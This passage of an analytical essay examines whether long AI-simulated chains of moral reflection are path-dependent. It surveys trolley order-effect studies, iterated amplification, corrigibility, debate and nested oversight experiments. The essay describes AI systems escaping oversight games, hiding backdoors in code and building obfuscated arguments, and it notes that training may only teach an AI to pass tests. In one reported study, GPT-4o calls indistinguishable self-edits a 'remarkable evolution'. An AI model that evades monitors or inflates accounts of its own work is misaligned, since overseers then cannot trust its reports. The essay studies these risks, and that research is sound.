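The 77% is probably too optimistic for real reflection. In this model, path dependence comes only from random choices between tied options. The agent has all the arguments from the beginning and weighs them together, so it can't hear one argument before another. Freivogel also expects more ties in realistic topics, which may involve over a hundred sentences instead of seven.

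Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model closer to Ana's situation, in which agents meet cases one at a time. When a case conflicts with an agent's principle, the agent can ignore its intuition about the case, put the case aside, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that fit the principle only loosely. Two agents with the same starting point and the same cases can choose differently while both follow the method correctly. In the simulations, agents left to themselves tended to diverge. Shared intuitions, shared starting principles and shared ways of handling conflict all limited the divergence, but agents could reach different endpoints even with much of this in common. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, it is largely because their members talk to each other.

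### Philosophers and the trolley

The best-known experiments on order in moral judgment use two scenarios about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can save the five only by shoving a person into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject shoving the person. One justification for this difference is the *doctrine of double effect*, according to which harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

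Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then Switch as well, while those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but didn't go on to accept Push. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

At the end, the participants said whether they accepted the doctrine itself. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also varied the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck. When both orders encouraged people to distinguish between the cases, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared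 with 28% when both encouraged people to treat the cases alike. Among those with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. All these philosophers had seen every scenario by then, so this looks just like Ana's case, in which the same material in a different order led to a different principle.

However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, didn't find the effect on the principle again. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of them saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody has to touch them.

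| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants: same rating for Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants: same rating for Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers in 2012: accept double effect | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers in 2015: accept double effect | 59% | 62% |

The evidence that order affects judgments about cases is therefore solid, but the evidence that it affects principles is doubtful. Only 66 philosophers in the second study took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to rule out a gap of 16 points like the one in 2012. An effect on principles would matter more for a chain. If order shifts Ana's rating of one case by a point, her later steps may be unaffected, but if it changes her principle, she will take the new principle into every later step.

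The 2015 experiment also tested whether thinking harder reduces the effect of order. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley scenarios and were less likely to give both cases the same rating (39% against 54%), but order affected them just as much. Knowing the trolley problem well, claiming expertise in it, or reporting a stable opinion about it beforehand didn't reduce the effect either. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

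### From one sitting to a long reflection

Fifteen seconds is very little time to reflect, and nobody has run the same comparison over a year. The philosophers had thought about such cases for much longer before the experiment, which suggests that long reflection doesn't make people immune to the order of a new questionnaire. But their answers that day couldn't show whether the order in which they first met the cases, perhaps as students, had shaped their existing views.

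The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks the order in which philosophers first met the trolley cases may have shaped their views. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, he quotes his own conjecture about cases in which the side track loops back towards the five people. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley in these cases, and Otsuka suggests this may be because they first met a looping case alongside the ordinary switch case. When he taught undergraduates a looping case alongside one like Push, before they had met the switch case, most of those who gave an opinion thought diverting the trolley was wrong. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at whether the order in which authors present the cases in published papers is related to the views they defend, and had seen no strong relationship.

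There are other reasons to expect short-term effects to fade. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, most changes in people's ratings from one week to the next didn't last. Someone who reflects for years also meets the same cases many times, in many orders, and can return to an argument they dismissed too quickly. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports durable effects from conversations designed to last about five minutes. The chatbot had instructions to push people's ratings in a chosen direction, though, which is a stronger influence than the order of two scenarios.

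Another commenter on the post suggested that telling people about order effects might help. Schwitzgebel thought it could also backfire, because the effects seem to come partly from people wanting to be consistent with what they have just said, and a warning might strengthen that wish. Even if the warning made their answers stable, those answers could still be wrong.

The experiments provide good evidence that order can affect a single step, even for people who are unusually good at moral argument, but little evidence about how often order determines the endpoint.

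### Knowing everything

The order of the steps might matter only while a person lacks information. If so, the two Anas would agree once they were fully informed. Several theories of a person's good rely on the idea of a fully informed self, but in the 1990s two philosophers argued that this idea may not make sense.

David Sobel points out in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing possible lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside. If the idealized person lives through them one after another, the earlier lives affect how the later ones feel. For example, someone who has already lived many kinds of life can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, unaware of the alternatives. Wiping her memory between lives and restoring it all at the end would solve that problem, but she would then have to weigh a mass of conflicting memories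 at once, and it isn't clear why her reaction should have any authority.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that appreciating a life takes a particular character as well as information. A very cautious person may have to become less cautious before she can see what is good about a life of risk. Enough such changes may leave the original person with no reason to accept the fully informed person's opinion.

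Carlsmith thinks there could be several galaxy Joes, fully informed versions of himself who value different things. Each eventually reads every book and has every experience, but reading one novel before another could lead them to different values. In his example of how this happens in ordinary life, you meet a woman who likes Stoic philosophy and cryptocurrency, follow her to Delaware, and there take up Seneca and make libertarian friends. Carlsmith also doubts that learning more facts would determine what to value. If the facts you know now can't determine what you should want for its own sake, knowing all the facts wouldn't change that.

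This last point seems the most important one for Ana. The two versions of her disagree about how much closeness should count, not about pigs or dogs, and there may be no further fact that would settle this.

### What to do when routes disagree

The simplest response is to hope that reflection converges. There is a good argument that someone with no firm views yet loses nothing by this. If all routes lead to one place, they gain by waiting to find out where it is, and if not, no endpoint is better than another. But Ana may already be sure of something, such as her loyalty to her family. If she hands that over to a process whose result depends on which essay came first, she can lose something she cares about and get nothing better in return.

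An AI could also act only on conclusions that most routes reach. This resembles CEV's rule that the AI should act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree, applied to the different people Ana could become. Carlsmith notes that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake without knowing which self is the right one. Ana's two versions may agree that farms should stop keeping hens in tiny cages but disagree about how to split a donation between a dog shelter and a campaign for pigs.

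Freivogel's simulations give this response some support. Across all starting positions, every sentence was accepted in one equilibrium and rejected in another. Among the equilibria reached from a single starting position, this was true in only 8 of 30,879 simulations.

However, the endpoint that most routes reach depends on which steps the designer includes. Ana's four steps have 24 possible orders, and B comes before C in exactly half of them, so neither endpoint has a majority. If the designer adds two more arguments for equal suffering, and Ana always keeps the principle she meets first, three quarters of the orders lead her to equal suffering. Adding two arguments for special ties instead would reverse the result. Conclusions shared by nearly all routes are safer, because they are harder to change by adding steps.

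Ana could instead choose the route herself. If she has seen where each one leads, she is choosing between endpoints by her present values, with the same strengths and weaknesses as any review by the starting person. If she hasn't, she is choosing without knowing the endpoints, and Carlsmith worries that such a choice might depend on the weather or on what someone had for breakfast. He still comes to think that people have to create some of their values by choosing them, because there may be no earlier fact about which idealized self is theirs. That gives Ana a good reason to make the choice in person, since a prediction that she would choose B first isn't the same as her choosing it.

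The remaining option is to accept that one person can have several legitimate endpoints. Freivogel similarly thinks reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position without justifying just any position. In his larger simulations, a typical set of arguments led 870 starting positions to only 22 equilibria. An AI that accepted this about Ana would report several forecasts instead of one ŝ₃₀₀. It could act on what they share and leave the rest to her, which seems the most reasonable approach when a decision can wait. When it can't, somebody still has to choose among the forecasts, which don't provide a way to do so.

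### Shuffling the steps

Researchers can check a chain for path dependence by running the same steps in many orders:

1. They start the model from one description of Ana and choose a set of steps that make sense in any order. An argument that uses a concept from an earlier step has to stay after it.
2. They draw random orders, since even ten steps have more than 3.6 million, and run the chain once for each.
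3. They run some of the orders several times without any change, to see how much the endpoint varies by chance.
4. They put the same questions to every predicted endpoint and compare the variation between orders with the variation within one order.
5. They repeat all this for many starting people.

If the endpoints vary widely with the order of the steps, the chain has failed to produce a single answer. The variation could reflect something true about Ana or a fault in the model, but either way a single forecast would be misleading.

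If the endpoints agree, the result is harder to interpret, because a model can be insensitive to order for reasons unrelated to Ana. For example, it might rarely revise its answers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated 1,000 everyday moral conflicts that people had posted online. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet debated GPT-4.1, Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%. Both are old models now, but a gap that large suggests that two models could give very different impressions of how much the order of Ana's steps matters. A model might also return to its usual view whatever it reads, in which case every order would lead to the same endpoint.

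Training can produce this kind of steadiness without better judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of two options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of morally ambiguous scenarios before training in moral argument and 6.6% after. But when the model was given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it still sided with whoever was giving the account about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%). It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem.

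The model can also cause routes to disagree. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations healthcare questions. When asked which of two patients should get treatment, they opted to choose the patient at random 83% of the time if the question came up within a longer conversation, and 64% if it came alone. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes it as unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people.

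The shuffled test therefore also needs to be run on people. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to hear B and then C a month later, or C and then B, and ask both groups for their views after another six months. Detecting an effect as large as the one on Switch (0.62 standard deviations) would take about 40 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 400. The model would forecast each person's final view for both orders in advance. If it predicted no difference but the groups differed, we could learn nothing about people from the model's agreement between routes.

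Even this can't show what a particular person would have concluded in the other order, because each volunteer follows only one. If some people hold on to the first argument they hear and others are swayed by the last, the group averages could match even though order affected everyone. The forecasts partly solve this problem. If a model predicts people's conclusions better when it is given the order they followed, then order affected individuals, even if the averages match.

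## Iterated amplification and other recursive schemes

For about ten years, AI safety researchers have tried to get trustworthy results out of many small steps so that they can train AI on tasks that no person can do or judge alone. Their best-known scheme is iterated amplification. It isn't meant to change anyone's values, but it raises the same question as Ana's chain, which is when something that holds for one step also holds for hundreds.

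### A person helped by copies of a model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. To train an AI to do this, someone has to tell it which answers are good. A person's snap judgment may be poor, and it would take ten years to see how each system turned out. But the person could judge better with assistants who looked into which routes each design serves badly, what it would cost and how often it would break down.

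In iterated amplification, the assistants are copies of the model in training:

1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model trains on the combined answers, so that it learns to produce them directly, without the person or the other copies.
4. The person takes a harder question, with copies of the improved model as assistants, and the cycle repeats.

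At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work without its help, and the model learns only the easiest answers. Once it can supply those, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns those answers too.

The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the first model imitates a person doing small tasks, the second imitates a person who can consult the first model, and so on, until the model does the work of a tree of people. If each person in the tree consults three others, the model imitates a team of 4 after the second round, 13 after the third and 29,524 after the tenth.

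In iterated amplification, nobody writes down the goal, so the model has to learn value judgments, such as how to weigh a transit system's cost against its convenience, from how the person combines the answers to subquestions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which a person inspects each new model with help from the previous one.

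### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing problems. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it goes after 16, then where an item in that position goes after another 16. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network and working out a variable's value from a list of definitions.

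A hand-written program broke up the questions, with no people involved, and a second model learned to imitate the program. Training used the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification reached similar accuracy, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question.

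Small errors built up in the shuffling task. The model was always a little less accurate than the team it was imitating. Each team was also slightly less accurate than the model one level down, because it needed several right answers from that model to produce one of its own. There were only five levels, so the total loss of accuracy was small.

The program could also catch some mistakes. In the shortest-route task, it checked that the suggested first stop was next to the starting point and returned a question mark if it wasn't. A check like this would be much harder to write for an answer about how much pigs matter.

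Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI described the idea as being at a very early stage and planned to involve people later. Some researchers doubt that the method would ever produce a very capable system. Steven Byrnes calls the whole line of research a dead end for this reason in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026).

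### Keeping values the same

The argument for the method's safety is by induction. The person at the start has the right values by definition, since the aim is an AI that serves that person. If the copies share those values, the person and the copies together should act on them. If each round of training then passes the values on, every later model will have them too, however capable.

This resembles the argument for trusting Ana's chain, but amplification has two advantages. First, it is supposed to add ability without changing values, so any change in values is a mistake. In Ana's chain, values are supposed to change, so noticing a change isn't enough to identify a mistake. Second, the person in the tree is always a present-day person, whom researchers can still question in the tenth round.

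Ana could therefore use amplification instead of a chain. She would ask how much farm animals should matter, and thousands of copies of a model trained on her judgments would look into what pigs feel, how good each argument is and which of her views conflict. She would then read their reports and decide. This keeps the present Ana in charge, but the copies would share her blind spots. A slaveholder who used the method would get advice from 29,524 copies that might reason very well about everything except slavery, the thing he was most wrong about.

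### Three agents and a vote

Christiano pointed out in 2016 that combining many decisions increases the chance of failure. Suppose ten agents contribute to a decision, each has a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad contribution spoils the result. The decision will be bad about 10% of the time. If ten such decisions feed into a larger one, the larger one will be bad 63% of the time, and after a third round failure is almost certain.

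This is much worse than an ordinary chain, where the chance of failure grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Here each round multiplies that chance by about ten until it nears 100%. Even if each agent failed only one time in a million, the combined decision would fail about 10% of the time after five rounds.

Christiano proposes *reliability amplification* as a remedy. Three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

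If each of the three agents has a chance ε of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε². The group has no defense in that case, but it is rare. Exactly one bad agent is much more likely, with a chance of about 3ε. If the group then chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single agent. The vote therefore helps only if the good agents recognize good proposals more often than chance.

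If they always can, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. Combining ten such groups brings it up to 0.3%, which is lower than at the start, and another cycle of voting and combining reduces it to about 0.03%. Starting from 5%, the same cycle raises the failure rate to 7%, and further cycles raise it more. The break-even point is about 3.5%, and below it the system can become more capable and more reliable at the same time.

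Christiano treated this as roughly the best case. He expected that a vote would more often divide the failure rate by some constant. If each vote only halves it, the agents need four votes to make up for combining ten decisions. Voting also takes time they could have spent on the question, so it makes them less capable. The scheme works only if combining decisions adds more ability than the extra votes take away. Christiano thought this quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

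A series of decisions is harder to protect than a single one. Three good agents may propose three different first moves, each as part of a different plan. Once the group picks one, only the agent who proposed it knows how to continue, and if that agent later fails, the others can't take over. So the agents have to agree on a shared plan as well as a move. In Ana's case, after each step, three copies of a model would have to agree on a full description of Ana that any of them could continue from, as well as on her answer to a single question.

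### When the vote doesn't help

The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model may not. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, and in a tenth of those cases all three fail together. The vote can't reduce the failure rate below 0.1%, and combining ten groups that answer different questions raises the rate to about 1.2%, which is worse than a single copy's 1%, even though 90% of each copy's failures are independent.

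Voting increases the error rate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of error, at least two of the three will be wrong 65% of the time. A model that tends to misjudge people like Ana could therefore become more confident about her as more copies vote.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. If one of three is bad but no more intelligent than the other two, they can argue back. If it is far more intelligent, it may sway the discussion towards proposals whose faults they can't see.

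The good agents must also be able to agree, even when there is no single right answer. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking at random. Good agents will usually propose different answers, and if they can't recognize each other's proposals as good, each votes only for its own. The group then chooses at random, so the failure rate stays at 1% however many agents take part.

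When planning a journey, any of the 99 good plans will do, so the group can pick one arbitrarily. But Ana has several reasonable ways to repair her views about dogs and pigs. Even if the vote reliably avoids bad answers, it might make a choice she would have wanted to make herself.

Like Carlsmith's copies who check copies, voting supports predictive trust more than normative trust. If nothing beyond the agents' approval determines what Ana *ought* to conclude, their agreement may show only that they came from the same model.

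### Systems that correct their own errors

Christiano had another reason for optimism, based on corrigibility, which applies to gradual errors as well as outright failures. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if, among other things, it helps the people in charge correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Suppose an AI has learned a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values and then helps build its successor. An AI that pursued its own goals would pass on the distortion, and the successor might add another. A corrigible AI would instead try to give the successor the overseer's actual values. It might not know exactly what those are, but it would know that the overseer wants the successor to have a more accurate version. Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next.

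Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", because any AI that starts close enough ends up in roughly the same place. He compares the series of AIs to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle if they stray, rather than people walking on a balance beam. In the notation for Ana's chain, the sensitivity factor L is below 1 inside the basin. Small departures would then correct themselves, which would also justify treating failure as yes-or-no, as the voting calculation does.

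He doesn't think an AI has to understand people very well to get into the basin. For instance, an AI can easily predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off. But he describes the argument as "not at all formal", and the basin would have to correct every kind of error. If each step shrinks 99 kinds of error by a tenth and enlarges one kind by a tenth, that one will be more than a hundred times larger after 50 steps.

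In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects that people and AIs can correct only the errors they notice. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix the leaks and the poor handling, and then they will learn nothing more from the lake tests, though most of the danger remains.

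An AI might face its real test after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. If it behaves badly in an earlier test, the easiest remedy is to train it on more examples of the problem. That may remove the cause, or it may only teach the AI to pass the earlier test.

Gillen accepts that better testing helps somewhat, but he thinks this route to a corrigible AI is almost certain to fail. He reaches this estimate by imagining flaws that would survive every available test, and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk.

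Researchers can take volunteers through a few real steps of reflection, but nobody has a theory good enough to estimate from the results what 250 steps would do to a person. Shipbuilders who have tested a ship only on a lake at least know enough about waves and steel to estimate what a storm would do to its hull.

Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks what happens if the overseer's values are distorted. The overseer might, for example, give too much weight to a current ideology or have no interest in hearing arguments against it. A corrigible AI would help such a person do what they want, so a good outcome also depends on a second basin, in which people with distorted values tend to move towards better ones. Dai doesn't know whether this second basin exists, but a defender of Ana's chain also has to hope that it does.

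One commenter on Dai's post hopes that good habits of reasoning could let a process remove mistakes faster than it adds them. The process would keep checking for mistakes, using its best current idea of what counts as one. But it is hard to see how the process would detect an error in that idea.

Another commenter worries about a slippery slope in which the people of the time consider every step cautious and beneficial, yet we would be right to reject the outcome. They suggest a biological test: if a change would leave people unable to survive as hunter-gatherers, it has damaged them, and their approval should count for much less. The test has the advantage of not depending on anyone's approval, and it would identify people who spend their lives stimulating the pleasure centers of their brains as damaged. But it would miss the egoist in Carlsmith's example of the novel, who would survive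 in the wild about as well as anyone else.

### Building in correction

Newer work tries to design AI that accepts correction, instead of relying on a basin to produce that acceptance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to turn nearly any goal into one that people can change through designated channels, with no loss of performance. The method aims to remove the AI's reason to resist changes by using its predictions of the reward it would get if it could block them at no cost. The method can extend to new agents that the AI builds, but the tests so far used two gridworlds, which are very simple simulated environments. For Ana, this could keep a mistaken chain open to correction, although someone would still have to notice the mistake.

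Although Byrnes rejects iterated amplification, he wants to keep Christiano's idea of an AI that acts only on plans its overseer would approve of. The timing of this approval matters a lot, because an AI that wanted approval afterwards could get it by brainwashing the overseer. If the overseer judges the plan as they are now, a plan to brainwash them scores badly.

Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. Alex is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex won't trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, even if he could get away with it, because the Hugh he imagines while planning the trick would be appalled. An AI that regarded today's Ana as Alex regards Hugh would turn down Gandhi's pills on her behalf.

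Two problems remain, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved them. An AI considers too many plans for a person to review, so it needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and the stand-in may differ from the real overseer. The plans may also involve ideas that the overseer has never come across. Ana's chain would run into both problems within a few steps.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

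*Debate* is another recursive scheme, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. The AIs can narrow the argument to one disputed claim, then to one disputed part of that claim, and so on until the judge has only a small point to decide.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report tests of this method with human debaters and judges. They found ways to deal with evasive answers and ambiguous language, but not with *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that even the honest debater can't locate.

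Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that these factors exist picks some number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which.

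Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, so a judge who learned to distrust that particular trick could still be misled. The debater repeatedly chooses supporting claims that are each probably true if the debater's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of all being true. Yet each claim sounds reasonable, and neither debater knows which ones are false.

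An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as a dishonest one, because it may also be long and depend on every step. In both cases the debaters disagree about whether there is probably a flaw, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive several. They expect this to limit iterated amplification, since the person at the top of the tree also relies on answers that look fine individually.

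Debaters can't avoid the problem by writing out their reasoning in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning which is short for an AI can become impossibly long when the AI spells it out in steps a person can judge.

The written record of Ana's chain could have a similar flaw. If one of its 300 steps rests on a bad argument, inspectors who examine 20 steps at random have only a 7% chance of examining that step, and they would still have to recognize that the argument is bad. The debaters in the RSA-2048 example at least know from a separate test that something is wrong, but nobody has such a test for whether ŝ₃₀₀ is a mistake.

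### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw in the other side's argument. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into smaller ones. A person judges only the small claim at the end. The further off the estimator's probabilities were, the larger the prover's reward, provided the prover was right about whether they were too high or too low.

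Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this with ten smaller claims, the estimator will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains little from hiding a flaw it can't find itself.

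Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power, if the prover makes only a few claims at a time. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is *stable*. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be mistaken, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance.

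If a conclusion instead depends on every one of 300 claims, ρ is 300, and a 0.1% doubt about each claim can add up to a 30% doubt about the conclusion. Repeatedly halving the argument lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but it takes nine levels to reach single claims. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of (1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. Here that is 1/2¹⁰, or about a thousandth, which leaves little to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones.

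If the prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't tell a correct unstable argument from an incorrect one. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain claims.

A long chain of reflection, in which each step builds on the one before, may be that kind of argument. Under a similar rule, an AI would act on Ana's predicted conclusions only where many separate considerations supported them, and would ignore any conclusion that depended on all 300 steps. The rule seems sensible, but an AI that followed it would lose much of what a deep chain was supposed to provide.

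The method also needs a person who can judge the small claim at the end, such as which version of a program a company is using. No one could do this in a debate about a late step in Ana's chain.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a whole series of checks would succeed. They studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger AI passes, it becomes the trusted checker of the next. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", and calculated their estimate from the results.

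They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above its opponent in a game should win ten times out of eleven. The estimates below are for a final opponent 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | identify the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
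| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so debate's large lead over the others is less impressive than it looks. The rates fall further when the gap in ability is larger.

Taking more steps makes each one easier, because the Guard faces an opponent closer to its own level. But every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard is 200 points better at a game than an opponent of equal general ability, and the final opponent is 500 points more capable overall. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, the formula that Engels and colleagues use gives these chances of success:

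| Number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3% |

Two steps are best in this case. Even an opponent no more capable than the Guard would win about a quarter of the time, so very small steps mostly add more chances to fail. The best number of steps varies with the game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do, so the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more, and a single step is best once the gap is large.

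This matters for Ana because the small-steps proposal assumes smaller steps are safer. If errors add up, replacing one large step with ten small ones helps only if each small step has less than a tenth of the large step's error. A model may well predict Ana's reaction to a paragraph better than her reaction to a book. But it also adds some error each time it writes a new description of her, however little she has changed.

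The percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, and told them to misbehave instead of training them to. They tested only single steps and assumed that success at one step doesn't affect the next, although in practice errors could compound or cancel. Their Guards also face an opponent trying to win. Ana's chain has no such opponent unless the model that predicts her has aims of its own, so its steps might fail less often. However, the researchers could see who had won these games.

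## Experiments in which language models revise values repeatedly

Researchers can easily have a language model revise a text about values over and over, but they can't take a person through hundreds of steps of reflection in a laboratory. Experiments with models show how a model behaves when it works from its own last output many times in a row, as the model forecasting Ana would have to, though they don't measure how Ana herself would change.

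### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. Each run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model read the current version, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations. It then either adopted the draft, with a note explaining the change, or declared that it had finished.

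In some runs, the model had no goal. In others, it was asked to make itself happier, or to make itself better by whatever standard it chose. Each model did three runs with each kind of instruction, for a total of 54. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

Whether a run stopped before the limit depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, after about three rounds on average. Grok-4 stopped in 67% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 44%, Gemini-3 Pro in 22% and GPT-4o in 11% (one run out of nine). Models also stopped more often when the instructions gave no goal (83% of runs) than when they asked for a better version (39%).

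The models that always stopped also discarded the largest shares of their own drafts. Opus discarded 72%, while GPT-4o discarded 4%. Gemini-3 Pro was an exception, discarding 44% but rarely stopping.

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds to see whether it would eventually finish, but it never did. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words for most of the run, though typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. In version 50, GPT-4o kept the eight sections of version 49 and changed their labels, so that "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", and described this in its note as a "remarkable evolution".

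Grok-4 made smaller edits and described them in similar terms. In one round it added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

### Comparing versions without labels

Stroganov then checked whether the new versions were better, using the runs in which the model had been asked for improvement. For a sample of changes, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the earlier prompt and once with the new one. The same model then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

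| Model | New version better | Earlier version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had adopted all 20 of its sampled changes as improvements, but it couldn't reliably tell any of the changed versions from the one before. GPT-5.1's earlier version beat its later one 8 to 3. GPT-5.1's prompts had grown from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the earlier prompts produced.

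Opus did best, but most of the Claude models' wins came from replacing an empty prompt with the first one they wrote. Of six comparisons of later changes, two showed an improvement, two showed a decline and two showed no clear difference. Even first prompts did not reliably help, beating the empty prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons across the five models.

These numbers are small. If GPT-5.1's versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. The GPT-4o result is harder to explain by chance, but it may partly reflect a poor judge. In all 20 comparisons, GPT-4o's preference reversed when the answers changed places, which means it picked the same position both times. Its preference for a position may have hidden some real differences in quality.

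The comparisons also covered only neighboring versions. Nobody compared GPT-4o's first prompt with its 101st, even though a hundred changes too small to notice could add up to a large one.

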